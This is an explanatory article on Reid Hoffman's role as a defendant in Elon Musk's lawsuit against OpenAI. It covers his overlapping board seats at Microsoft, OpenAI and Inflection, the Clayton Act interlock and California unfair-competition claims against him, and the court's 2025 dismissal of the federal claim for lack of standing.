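# Reid Hoffman as a defendant in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

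## The lawsuit and the posts Hoffman held

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn. In November 2024 Elon Musk made him a defendant in a lawsuit against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Musk had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and he mainly alleged that its leaders had turned a charity into a business. Hoffman was peripheral to that dispute, and Musk sued him on two of 26 counts, one under federal antitrust law and one under California's unfair-competition law. The federal claim concerned the years when Hoffman sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft. Lawyers call this an interlocking directorate, or interlock, when the two corporations compete. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the federal claim in March 2025 because Hoffman had left OpenAI's board about twenty months before Musk sued him and the plaintiffs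 could show no continuing injury for a court to remedy.

### Four posts and their dates

Hoffman held four posts that bear on the case. From early 2022 until March 2023 he held all of them together.

| Post | Began | Ended, or position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General partner, Greylock Partners (venture capital) | Joined the firm in 2009 | Still a partner, but not a general partner in the fund Greylock was raising in August 2023 |
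| Director, Microsoft | 14 March 2017 | Still a director; leaves at the annual meeting on 8 December 2026 |
| Director, OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) | March 2018 | March 2023 |
| Co-founder and director, Inflection AI | Company incorporated 3 February 2022 | Undated profiles still show him on the board |

Hoffman joined Greylock in 2009, according to both Greylock and Inflection AI. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint*, Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), called him a general partner, meaning one of the partners who run a fund, when they described OpenAI's board of 2022. That title was correct for 2022. In August 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that he would not be a general partner in the firm's next fund, of $1 billion. According to PYMNTS's *Reid Hoffman Reduces Role at Greylock Partners to Focus on AI*, which summarised the story, he would stay on as a "strategic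 partner" and might still make the occasional investment. His tie to Greylock was therefore looser when Musk sued him than when he sat on OpenAI's board.

Hoffman's appointment to Microsoft's board took effect on 14 March 2017, according to *Microsoft announces addition to board and quarterly dividend* (Microsoft, 2017). He had sold LinkedIn to the company for $26.2 billion the year before, as Kachwala (2026) notes in *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to step down from Microsoft's board*. Shareholders re-elected him in December 2025, over the opposition of a conservative shareholder group. On 2 June 2026 he told Microsoft that he would not stand again, and Microsoft said in a regulatory filing that his decision was not due to any disagreement, according to GeekWire (2026). Hoffman said he was leaving to return to "founder mode" at Manas AI, his drug-discovery startup, according to Bloomberg's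 *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026). The company's proxy statement in October confirmed a December departure, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) gives the date of the annual meeting as 8 December. Hoffman has therefore been a Microsoft director throughout the lawsuit so far, and he sat on both boards until he gave up the OpenAI seat in 2023.

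Hoffman was involved with OpenAI before he held that seat, and its launch announcement listed him among its donors. Reuters (2023) reported that he had invested in and advised the organisation since its founding in 2015, though "invested" is a loose term for the early years because a nonprofit has no shares to sell. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, his charitable foundation was one of its first investors.

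The start of Hoffman's OpenAI directorship is the least certain date in the table. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) gives March 2018, but in a passage where the judge was setting out the plaintiffs' complaints rather than deciding a disputed fact. He had certainly joined by March 2019, when OpenAI named him among its directors in announcing the for-profit arm. Musk resigned on 21 February 2018, so if the March 2018 date is right, Hoffman joined the month after Musk left. A later start would cut the overlap with his Microsoft post from five years to about four, but would not change the date the overlap ended, which decided the federal claim.

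The two companies also formed close commercial ties in those years. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and by Musk's account its total commitment had reached $13 billion by late 2023. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology.

Inflection AI made Hoffman's position more awkward. He founded it with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and it built a chatbot called Pi that competed with ChatGPT. Toberoff and Parkkinen state that Inflection was incorporated on 3 February 2022 and that Hoffman was a director there while he served on the other two boards. Based on those dates, he could have sat on all three for about thirteen months. It is less clear whether he still has the Inflection seat. Greylock's biography of him and NFX's *Investing Profile*, a third-party directory of investors, both list it, but neither entry is dated.

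### Why he left OpenAI's board

Hoffman announced his departure from OpenAI's board in a LinkedIn post on 3 March 2023. He said he was leaving mainly because Greylock was funding companies that paid to use OpenAI's tools, such as the presentation-software maker Tome, and he wanted to back more of them. If he stayed on the board while holding stakes in some of OpenAI's customers, he might appear to be winning them favours.

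NECN reproduced the key passage, in which Hoffman asked whether his place on the board of a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, would "potentially look like it's leading to differential economic advancement". He added that OpenAI and its board had been careful about conflicts of interest from the beginning and had avoided them so far. He said leaving would let him deal with any future problem in advance, both for OpenAI and for the Greylock companies he had backed. He said he was still an "ally" of OpenAI, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied publicly that he looked forward to collaborating further.

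GeekWire reports that Hoffman also cited his role as a founder of Inflection, alongside Greylock's investments. He kept his seat at Microsoft, the overlap over which Musk later sued him, and it is not among the reasons given in any of these accounts.

Eight months later, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) gave a different account, citing unnamed people who said that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and had been adamant about it. One of them said that Hoffman had played down his part in Inflection, telling people that the company existed largely to help Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment and Altman did not respond.

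The two versions agree that there was at least the appearance of a conflict, and Altman may have pressed the same concern that Hoffman then wrote about. They differ on who decided that Hoffman should step down. The evidence against Hoffman's account on that point is anonymous, but it is specific and came from more than one person. Musk's lawyers still used it, writing in a footnote that Hoffman had been "reportedly reluctant to step down".

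### Microsoft's deal with Inflection

Inflection did not last long as a rival to OpenAI. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and made Suleyman chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI. It also licensed Inflection's models in a deal worth $650 million, according to GeekWire. Inflection remained a separate company and turned to selling AI to businesses.

This was an unusual way to absorb a competitor. Microsoft did not buy Inflection's shares, so shareholders could receive money only through Inflection. News reports at the time said that Inflection would use the licence fee to give Greylock and its other backers somewhat more than they had invested. That was a modest return for investors in a young AI company in 2024, though the business had just lost most of its staff.

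Hoffman was a director of Microsoft, which paid the money, and a co-founder of the company that received it. He was also a partner in a firm that had invested in that company. Three months before the deal, Meyer (2023) had cited his position in *Fortune* as an example of a wider problem with conflicts of interest on boards. Microsoft was building its AI business around its Copilot assistants while Hoffman, one of its directors, had co-founded another AI company. Meyer reported that corporate governance experts were saying some of the most powerful people in Silicon Valley should step down from boards over such conflicts.

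The UK's Competition and Markets Authority classified the arrangement as a merger, even though Microsoft had acquired staff and a licence rather than a company. The classification gave the authority jurisdiction to review the deal but was not a finding of wrongdoing by Microsoft. Toberoff and Parkkinen cited it and argued that Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid being treated as a buyer, and had used similar tactics in its dealings with OpenAI. They did not mention in that footnote that the authority had cleared the deal in September 2024, after finding no realistic prospect that it would substantially lessen competition.

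### The lawsuit up to November 2024

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, in California state court in San Francisco. He withdrew that case in June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. On 5 August he filed a new suit in federal court in the Northern District of California, where the case went to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. The defendants at that point were Altman, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and a group of OpenAI companies. Hoffman was not among them, and the complaint contained no interlock claim.

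Both appeared on 14 November 2024, when Musk filed the 107-page First Amended Complaint. His lawyers said three events had prompted it: OpenAI was now actively converting itself into a for-profit company, its safety practices had gone from bad to harmful, and OpenAI and Microsoft were extracting promises from investors not to fund competitors. None of this involved Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board in spring 2023.

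The amendment added two plaintiffs. One was xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the chatbot Grok. This changed the character of the suit, because xAI competes with OpenAI and Microsoft and could claim harm as a competitor, whereas Musk's own grievance was that of a donor. But Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month Hoffman left OpenAI's board, so the company had existed for at most a few weeks of the overlap in Hoffman's posts that it was complaining about.

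The other new plaintiff was Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink. She sued derivatively, meaning she claimed to assert the rights of OpenAI's nonprofit rather than her own; Musk sued both derivatively and on his own behalf. Zilis was an OpenAI director from 11 March 2019 until 23 March 2023, so she served beside Hoffman for almost four years and resigned within three weeks of his announcement. In the complaint, Zilis and her co-plaintiffs describe her as one of the "only truly independent directors" of 2022 and place Hoffman in the camp aligned with Altman and Brockman.

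The four new defendants had little in common. Microsoft was by far the largest. It was OpenAI's main investor and, according to Musk, had come to control the company. Rob Bonta, the Attorney General of California, was named only because one of the counts, for self-dealing, rested on a state law that requires the Attorney General to be a party. Musk's lawyers had asked him to join as a plaintiff, but he had not yet agreed, so they listed him as a defendant without accusing him of anything.

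Hoffman was the third. The fourth, Deannah Templeton, was in the position most like his. She was a longtime Microsoft executive who held a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

Microsoft obtained its observer seat as a result of the upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI's board, which had shrunk from nine members to six in the months after Hoffman left, dismissed Altman on 17 November but reinstated him as chief executive within days under pressure from staff, investors and Microsoft. Most of the directors who had removed him resigned. Microsoft gave up the seat on 9 July 2024, when, according to Musk's lawyers, antitrust agencies in the United States and Europe had grown suspicious of how close the two companies were. Templeton took her seat eight months after Hoffman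 had left his, so the two links between the boards that Musk complained of never existed at the same time.

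## What Musk's complaint accused Hoffman of

Musk's First Amended Complaint made claims against Hoffman only in Counts 16 and 17. In the first footnote, Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen, wrote that "Defendants", their collective term for OpenAI, Microsoft and the others being sued, excluded Hoffman and Templeton outside those two counts. Musk therefore did not accuse Hoffman of defrauding him, breaking a contract with him or betraying OpenAI's charitable trust, and did not sue him over the alleged pressure on investors not to fund rivals.

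Musk and xAI brought Count 16, which alleges interlocking directorates under Section 8 of the Clayton Act, and Count 17, which alleges unfair competition under California law.

### The elements of Section 8

Congress passed Section 8 in 1914. Its current text, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, bars anyone from serving at the same time as a director or officer of two competing corporations if each is above a certain size. Two corporations count as competitors if an agreement between them to stop competing would break the antitrust laws.

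The rule is preventive, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that the shared director did any harm, as the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held in *TRW v. Federal Trade Commission* (1981). But Congress made exceptions for companies that compete only a little. The table compares the elements and exceptions with what Musk's lawyers pleaded about Hoffman.

| Section 8 | What the lawyers pleaded |
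|---|---|
| One person | Hoffman, as a director of both companies |
| At the same time | On Microsoft's board since March 2017; left OpenAI's "in or about March 2023" |
| Two corporations engaged in commerce | Microsoft and OpenAI, Inc., with Greylock added on a separate theory |
| Competitors | Microsoft's Copilot competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT |
| Each has more than $48,559,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits | Microsoft, OpenAI, Inc. and Greylock all do |
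| Exception: either company's competing sales are below $4,855,900 | All three firms have more |
| Exception: either company's competing sales are below 2% of its total sales | All three firms are at or above 2% |
| Exception: both companies' competing sales are below 4% of their total sales | All three firms are at or above 4% |

The lawyers pleaded the last four rows "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them but cannot yet vouch for them, and gave no accounts or sales figures in support. The dollar amounts are the ones the Federal Trade Commission set in January 2024. The commission adjusts them each year for changes in national output, and they were lower while Hoffman sat on both boards.

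### The seats at Microsoft and OpenAI

The complaint's main theory against Hoffman takes up one paragraph, number 374. It alleges that he sat on OpenAI's board while he was a Microsoft director, and that the two companies compete.

Hoffman's was formally the simplest interlock in the case because he had a vote on both boards. Templeton only observed OpenAI's meetings, and Musk's lawyers conceded that no case seemed to have applied Section 8 to a non-voting director. They did so in Toberoff and Parkkinen's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024), which they filed on 29 November, two weeks after the amended complaint, to ask the judge to restrain the defendants until trial. In the same motion, they wrote that Hoffman's service on both boards from March 2018 to March 2023 "clearly violated section 8".

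Musk's lawyers named Microsoft and OpenAI in the same count as Hoffman, because *TRW* also forbids a corporation to choose a director who would create an interlock. They alleged that Altman and Brockman had encouraged or at least permitted the arrangement.

### Greylock and deputization

In paragraph 375, the lawyers added a second theory, that Hoffman's two board seats were also an interlock because he held them while he was a general partner at Greylock. They called this "a deputization or indirect interlock theory". Deputization means that a firm sits on a board through a person who acts as its representative. Without a rule like this, a company could send one employee to its own board and another to a rival's, and claim that no single person sat on both.

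The idea comes from a securities case, *Blau v. Lehman* (1962). A partner in the investment bank Lehman Brothers sat on the board of an oil company, Tide Water, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether that made the bank a director too. The justices wrote that it would have if Lehman had deputized him to do a director's work "not for himself but for Lehman", but they accepted the lower courts' finding that Lehman had not done so.

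Judges have since applied similar reasoning to Section 8, according to the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025). The Justice Department and the FTC filed it in Musk's case that January to explain the law, and took no position on the facts. They say the key question is whether one can legitimately say that the firm, as an entity, is serving as the director, which depends on the facts of each case.

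Musk's lawyers pleaded almost no such facts about Greylock. They did not allege in paragraph 375 that the firm picked Hoffman for either board, instructed him or received reports from him. They made a fuller allegation about Templeton, writing that Microsoft had tasked her "to represent Microsoft, rather than herself as an individual".

Musk's lawyers also did not explain in the complaint how Greylock, which does not sell chatbots, competed with anybody. In a footnote to the injunction motion, they said that Greylock had invested in numerous competing AI startups, some of which Hoffman oversaw himself. But Greylock is a partnership, and Section 8 covers corporations. The lawyers called this "a complex and evolving area of law" and did not rely on the Greylock theory in asking for the injunction, though it stayed in the complaint.

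### Inflection's absence from the interlock count

Inflection looks like a more natural candidate for a second interlock, because Section 8 requires direct competition. Toberoff and Parkkinen wrote that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, competed directly with Grok, ChatGPT and Copilot, and they called Hoffman's simultaneous service on the boards of OpenAI, Microsoft and Inflection "highly conflicted".

All of this is in the narrative part of the complaint. The interlock count, paragraphs 368 to 382, never mentions Inflection. Its first paragraph incorporates everything before it, as is routine, so the facts about Inflection are technically included. But the lawyers did not allege in the count that Hoffman's Inflection seat was an unlawful interlock, and their allegations about size and sales cover only Microsoft, OpenAI, Inc. and Greylock.

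The omission may be because Inflection probably had little or no competing revenue while Hoffman held both seats. It released Pi in May 2023, two months after he left OpenAI's board. The lawyers gave another reason for not pressing an Inflection claim in the motion. Microsoft had since hired most of Inflection's staff, which they said "may make causation a complex inquiry".

The complaint made no claim about Hoffman's seats on the boards of Microsoft and Inflection. Musk's lawyers said in the motion that he was still on Inflection's "vestigial" board, and he was certainly still a director of Microsoft. If they were right, he was on both boards when Musk sued him, and a claim about the two companies would have avoided the timing problem on which the Microsoft-OpenAI claim failed. But by late 2024 Inflection had given up its consumer business, and the lawyers would have struggled to show that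 it still competed with Microsoft.

### Access to OpenAI's internal papers

Musk's lawyers also alleged in paragraph 169 that OpenAI's bylaws gave Hoffman and Microsoft "open access to all internal OpenAI, Inc. materials". In paragraph 380 they connected this access to the purpose of Section 8, which they described as preventing competitors from sharing sensitive information or using a common director to coordinate. They said that allowing Hoffman to serve had undermined that purpose.

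In these two paragraphs, the lawyers alleged that Hoffman had the opportunity to pass information to Microsoft, but they did not identify a document he passed, or a meeting or date at which he did so. They came closest in paragraph 227, a list of xAI's injuries, where they alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had exchanged "customer lists, pricing data, and research". That paragraph names only categories of information and does not mention Hoffman. Microsoft was also OpenAI's investor, its supplier of computing power and the exclusive licensee of its technology, so it could learn a good deal about OpenAI's business in other ways. Musk would have had to separate what Microsoft learned through Hoffman from what it learned through its contracts with OpenAI.

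None of this defeats a Section 8 claim, since holding the two seats is itself the violation, but it mattered more for the injunction. Musk's lawyers wanted the judge to bar the defendants from holding interlocking directorships in generative AI. They also wanted her to stop Hoffman, Microsoft and OpenAI from using any competitively sensitive information he had acquired, and from continuing any plans he had coordinated. A ban on using information is hard to write or obey if nobody has said what the information is.

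The plaintiffs' evidence about Hoffman came mostly from the press. They quoted an unnamed person who said that he "became a key negotiating force between Microsoft and the Altman-Brockman team". They cited the same exhibit to say that he had helped install Bret Taylor as OpenAI's chairman after the upheaval of November 2023. Hoffman therefore seems to have played this negotiating role after he left the board, so it is weak evidence of what he did as a board member. For the claim that he still referred to non-public information about OpenAI, they cited four seconds of a recording.

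Musk's lawyers gave more weight to remarks Hoffman had made in interviews. He had talked about switching "hats" between the companies he served. In one interview he said he believed he should not be in the room when those companies negotiated with each other, and in another he said he sometimes was. The lawyers took this as indifference to the law. Hoffman may only have been describing a loose version of recusal, the usual way for directors to handle a conflict. But the lawyers were right that recusal would not make an interlock between competitors legal, because Section 8 forbids holding both seats at all.

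### Did the companies compete before March 2023?

In one heading, Musk's lawyers stated that Microsoft and OpenAI were competitors "at all relevant times". Under *TRW*, courts look mainly at whether customers could use one company's product in place of the other's. They also consider whether the industry treats the products as rivals, whether the companies make them in similar ways and whether each company has distinct customers.

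Nearly all the evidence in the motion dates from after Hoffman left OpenAI's board. Musk's lawyers relied on Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2024, which listed OpenAI as a competitor. They had said in the complaint that this was "the very first time" it did so, which means that no Microsoft annual report had listed OpenAI as a competitor while Hoffman sat on both boards. They also pointed out that the paid versions of ChatGPT and Copilot both cost $20 a month, but Microsoft introduced that Copilot subscription in January 2024, ten months after he left.

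For about the first two years of the overlap, OpenAI had no commercial product, and Musk's lawyers wrote that its initial findings had "little commercial value". OpenAI began charging developers for access to GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Microsoft announced a rival chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and renamed it Copilot later that year. Hoffman announced his departure on 3 March 2023, so the rivalry alleged in paragraph 374 had by then existed for less than a month.

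Musk's lawyers could have made a stronger argument in the interlock count. From late 2021, Microsoft offered some customers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, while OpenAI sold access to them directly. A business could buy much the same thing from either company, which is closer to the *TRW* test than anything in that count.

The date also matters because Section 8 has a grace period. A director who was eligible when elected has a year to resolve the conflict if a later change in the company's affairs makes the position unlawful. Microsoft's shareholders had last re-elected Hoffman in December 2022. If the companies became competitors when the Bing chatbot launched, he had until February 2024 to give up one of the seats, and he gave one up within weeks. If they became competitors through the sale of GPT-3 in late 2021, the year ended before he left.

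The complaint also alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect merged: "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft." Proving this would have weakened the interlock count, which depended on the two companies being competitors. Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories as alternatives, and in the motion Musk's lawyers argued that the companies were either competitors or parties to an unregulated merger, though they could not have won on both theories for the same period.

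### The exceptions for small competing sales

Even if the companies did compete, the exceptions in the table were a serious obstacle. In the motion, the lawyers cited *TRW* to argue that Section 8 has no exception for trivial competition, but Congress added three in 1990, nine years after that decision. The lawyers knew of them, since they wrote in a footnote on the previous page that the "safe-harbor provisions" did not apply and that the defendants had to prove otherwise.

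It is unclear which OpenAI entity's sales should count for the dollar exception. Hoffman was a director of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. The lawyers alleged in paragraph 378 that it had more than $4,855,900 in competitive sales, but in paragraph 242 they put its 2022 revenue at only $44,485, less than 1% of that amount. They could answer that the nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiaries were one enterprise, as they alleged elsewhere, and a court might well have agreed.

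That answer would not help them overcome the 2% exception, which applies if *either* company's competing sales are below 2% of its own total. Microsoft is so large that its own share determines whether the exception applies, regardless of how much of OpenAI's revenue came from products that competed with Microsoft's.

Section 8 measures sales over each company's last completed financial year. When Hoffman left OpenAI in March 2023, Microsoft's had ended in June 2022, and the company had reported revenue of about $198 billion for it:

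2% × $198 billion ≈ $4 billion

To fall outside the exception, Microsoft would have needed about $4 billion that year from products that competed with OpenAI's. The year ended in June, five months before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft was then offering OpenAI's models on Azure only to selected customers, and it had put GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on general sale that month. These products very likely brought in far less than $4 billion.

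The calculation is only an illustration. Both sides could have argued over which products to count, and Microsoft would have had to produce the figures. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the claim on standing without resolving this question. It noted the thresholds and said in a footnote that "two safe harbors apply", but did not apply either one to Hoffman.

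### The unfair-competition count

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff also sue under this section over violations of other laws. Musk's lawyers listed nine kinds of misconduct in paragraph 387, and the first was all the conduct behind every other claim in the complaint. The count included Hoffman's alleged interlock only through that first item, since the other eight don't concern interlocking boards. None of the nine mentions Hoffman.

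Read literally, the count accuses Hoffman of far more. The footnote that excluded him from the term "Defendants" made an exception for this count, which alleges that "Defendants" solicited donations from Musk under false pretences. It also alleges tax fraud, a failure to notify the government of a merger, and the copying of 209,707 works from the *New York Times*. The complaint pleads nothing to connect Hoffman with any of this. By April 2025 the dispute had narrowed to the interlocks. MLex's *Musk calls dismissal of Microsoft defendants from OpenAI litigation 'unwarranted'* (2025) describes the state claim against him and Templeton as one over "their service as interlocking directors".

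The state count may have been broader than the federal one, though, because a practice can be unfair without being unlawful. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that conduct between competitors is unfair if it threatens an early-stage violation of antitrust law or goes against that law's "policy or spirit". The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission told the judge she could look to the federal ban on unfair methods of competition for guidance. They cited a 1977 decision in which the commission refused to let certain interlocks escape through "the allegedly porous wording of Section 8". Under that approach, it might not have mattered that Greylock was a partnership.

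The 2% exception would have been harder to avoid, because the *Cel-Tech* court also held that plaintiffs cannot use Section 17200 against conduct that legislation has made lawful. Musk could have replied that Congress had only declined to prohibit small interlocks, which is not quite the same as making them lawful.

A private plaintiff under Section 17200 must also have lost money or property because of the practice. The losses the lawyers listed were Musk's donations, other money he had provided, and property interests such as leased office space. Musk gave those things to support a charity, and the lawyers did not explain how Hoffman's seat on Microsoft's board had caused Musk to lose any of them. They listed no loss of money or property by xAI in the same paragraph of the complaint. They asked for restitution and an injunction on this count, whereas they had claimed triple damages for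 the interlock count.

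## Hoffman's defence and the dismissal of the federal claim

Hoffman defeated the interlock count by pointing out that he had left OpenAI's board long before Musk sued him, so there was no shared directorship for a judge to end.

### Hoffman's public comments

Hoffman has criticised Musk and the lawsuit but does not appear to have commented publicly on the claims against him. In an interview that Connecticut Public (2025) carried on 31 January, he said he had lost Musk as a friend over Musk's political posts on X, and he accused Musk of spreading "lies and slanders" in them. He also alluded to their disagreement about OpenAI.

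He was more direct in late April 2025, at a conference run by the news site Semafor. He said that Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company "while he's accelerating his own efforts" at xAI, and that Musk had a "complete lack of credibility". He argued that OpenAI could pursue its mission well as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may put a stated purpose ahead of profit. He was responding to Musk's main case against OpenAI, in which Hoffman was not a defendant.

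### The defence in court

OpenAI's lawyers, opposing the injunction in December 2024, argued that there was "no live 'case or controversy'" because neither Hoffman nor Templeton was still affiliated with OpenAI's board. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission later quoted this passage. The "case or controversy" requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which allows federal courts to decide only actual disputes. OpenAI and Microsoft also contested the antitrust claims more broadly, telling the court that they worked together on limited tasks and had no agreement that violated federal law, according to Law360's *Altman, Microsoft Downplay Market Power In Musk Injunction Move* (2024).

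Early in 2025, Hoffman joined Microsoft and Templeton in moving to dismiss the complaint, according to Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025). They shared an interest in defeating the interlock count, because Musk was suing Microsoft over the same overlaps.

Musk's lawyers had anticipated this defence in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, where they wrote that the two departures were "no defense" and relied on the rule about voluntary cessation. Under that rule, a defendant usually cannot end a case merely by stopping the challenged conduct after being sued, because he could resume it once the case was dismissed.

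The lawyers also argued that the defendants were likely to reoffend. Hoffman had been reluctant to resign, they wrote, and nobody had promised to avoid interlocks in future. They also cited Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, though he was not a defendant. Taylor had launched an AI company called Sierra in 2024, which they said competed directly with OpenAI.

### The agencies' statement of interest

The Justice Department and the FTC disputed OpenAI's argument in their statement, filed on 10 January 2025. They wrote that ending an interlock, for example through a resignation, "is not sufficient, on its own, to moot a claim" under Section 8, and asked the judge not to hold otherwise.

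The agencies relied partly on the risk of a repeat violation. In *TRW*, the 1981 appeals court decision, the court refused to treat the case as moot even though the director had resigned, decided not to stand again and sworn to avoid such posts. The agencies argued that a judge should ask whether a defendant might break Section 8 again in any way, not only by returning to the same board. That is a broader question for someone like Hoffman, who founds and invests in AI companies while sitting on other boards.

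The agencies also said that if two companies use a shared director to exchange commercial secrets, they can go on distorting competition after he leaves, for as long as they hold the information and it remains sensitive. In the agencies' view, a plaintiff who properly pleads either a likely repeat or this continuing harm therefore has a live claim.

The government had a practical reason to care, because a rule that any resignation ends the case would have weakened its position in other disputes over interlocks. It had undone or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies in the previous few years.

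The agencies took no position on the facts or on how the judge should decide the motion. Reuters' headline, *US supports Musk argument in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), is fair about the legal point, but the agencies did not say that Hoffman had broken the law.

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) was less reserved. In it, Ferguson wrote that he was glad to see the commission defending Musk after what he called a "multi-year war" against him. Fellow FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined the statement. Ferguson, who became the commission's chairman later that month, objected to a separate argument about unfair-competition law but not to the passage on resignations.

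### The February hearing

Gonzalez Rogers heard the injunction motion on 4 February. *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn’t stopped* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) reports that she had "significant concerns" about Hoffman and Templeton's presence on OpenAI's board. Her sharpest remarks were about Templeton, who she said "actually should not be there". She asked what the point was of an observer sitting through the board's discussions if not to pass on what she heard.

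This sounded promising for Musk, but she also said at the hearing that she would dismiss some of his claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). A month later, she dismissed the interlock count. Although she had raised concerns about whether the arrangements had been proper, her ruling addressed whether Musk and xAI could still seek a court remedy for them.

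### The order of 4 March 2025

The US District Court for the Northern District of California denied the injunction in a 16-page order, with about three pages on the interlocks. Gonzalez Rogers first considered whether there was a live dispute. She put Hoffman's departure from OpenAI's board at about a year and a half before the injunction motion, though it was more than 20 months, and Templeton's at four months before it.

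She then turned to the two cases Musk relied on. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the government sued a director over interlocking directorates, and he resigned immediately afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the case could continue, because a defendant would otherwise be "free to return to his old ways". But it also upheld the trial judge's refusal to issue an injunction, since the government had not shown that the director was likely to repeat the conduct.

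*TRW* was closer to Hoffman's situation because the director in that case had resigned before the FTC filed its complaint. The appeals court still followed *W. T. Grant*.

Gonzalez Rogers found that neither case could help Musk, because of a later Supreme Court decision, *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). An environmental group had sued a manufacturer for failing to file reports about hazardous chemicals on time, but the manufacturer had filed them before the suit began. The federal government, which was not a party, argued that courts should presume a threat of future harm when a defendant stops the challenged conduct in response to litigation, even before the complaint is filed. The Court replied that this "makes a sword out of a shield". A plaintiff can use the presumption to continue a case that was valid when filed, but not to establish the injury he needs to bring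 one.

The government had therefore lost a very similar argument in 1998. The agencies did not mention *Steel Co.* in their statement in Musk's case, and Musk's lawyers did not mention it in their injunction motion.

The judge took the difference between standing and mootness from *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). Standing is the requirement that a plaintiff have a real injury that the court can remedy when the suit is filed. Mootness is the loss of a live dispute after a suit has been properly filed. The distinction determines who has to prove what:

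- If the question is mootness, the defendant must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur.
- If the question is standing, the plaintiff must show that the conduct will probably occur or continue, and that the threatened injury is "certainly impending".

Gonzalez Rogers treated the question as one of standing rather than mootness, so Musk and xAI had to prove that Hoffman would return, instead of Hoffman having to prove that he would not. She held that voluntary cessation was irrelevant because the interlocks had ended before anyone sued over them: "There was no claim to moot." She added that she could not accept the argument from *TRW* without contradicting the later Supreme Court decisions.

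### The dates

| Date | Event | Months since Hoffman left |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Hoffman leaves OpenAI's board; Musk starts xAI | 0 |
| November 2023 | Templeton becomes an observer on the board | 8 |
| July 2024 | Templeton leaves | 16 |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk files the federal suit, with no interlock claim | 17 |
| 14 November 2024 | Musk and xAI add the interlock claim | 20 |
| 29 November 2024 | Musk, Zilis and xAI move for the injunction | 20 |
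| 4 March 2025 | Gonzalez Rogers dismisses the interlock claim | 24 |

Musk could not have solved the problem by adding the claim in August, because Templeton had already been gone for almost four weeks.

xAI had at most a few weeks to sue Hoffman while the interlock was still in place, so it is hard to find a filing date that would have worked for this claim. Musk could not easily have sued instead. In another part of the order, on the alleged pressure on investors, Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk lacked standing because he "is not xAI" and had shown no antitrust injury to himself.

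### Hoffman's regret at leaving

Musk and xAI could still have had standing if Hoffman had been about to return. They submitted news articles and interviews that suggested he was unhappy about resigning. Gonzalez Rogers held that his dissatisfaction, "without more", did not create a credible threat of a future interlock.

This seems right, since Hoffman could have rejoined the board only if OpenAI took him back, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence that it planned to. Their best evidence of his regret was a 2023 Semafor report, in which anonymous sources said Altman had insisted that Hoffman leave. If that was true, Altman was unlikely to invite him back while the conflict remained.

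The plaintiffs also argued that the resignations happened only because antitrust regulators were suspicious, but the judge found no concrete evidence of this. The scrutiny that Musk's lawyers described in their motion dated from July 2024, so it might have explained Templeton's exit but not Hoffman's.

In footnote 8, Gonzalez Rogers granted the pending motion to dismiss Count 16 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and wrote that "further briefing on this topic is not necessary".

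### Weak points in the ruling

The order is persuasive on whether Hoffman would return to a board, but it deals less fully with the information Microsoft and OpenAI might already have obtained through the interlocks. Musk had also asked the judge to stop the companies from benefiting from that information, and this request did not depend on Hoffman rejoining a board. Gonzalez Rogers mentioned the request when she described the motion, but went on to examine the threat of a new interlock instead.

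The passage she quoted from *Steel Co.* does not rule out such a claim, because it bars an injunction over past conduct only "if unaccompanied by any continuing, present adverse effects". The agencies had told her that retained information could be a continuing harm, but she did not discuss their statement in the order.

Musk's lawyers had not said what the information was, and anything Hoffman learned as an OpenAI director was at least 20 months old by the time of the motion. The judge could have reached the same result by refusing the injunction for lack of evidence.

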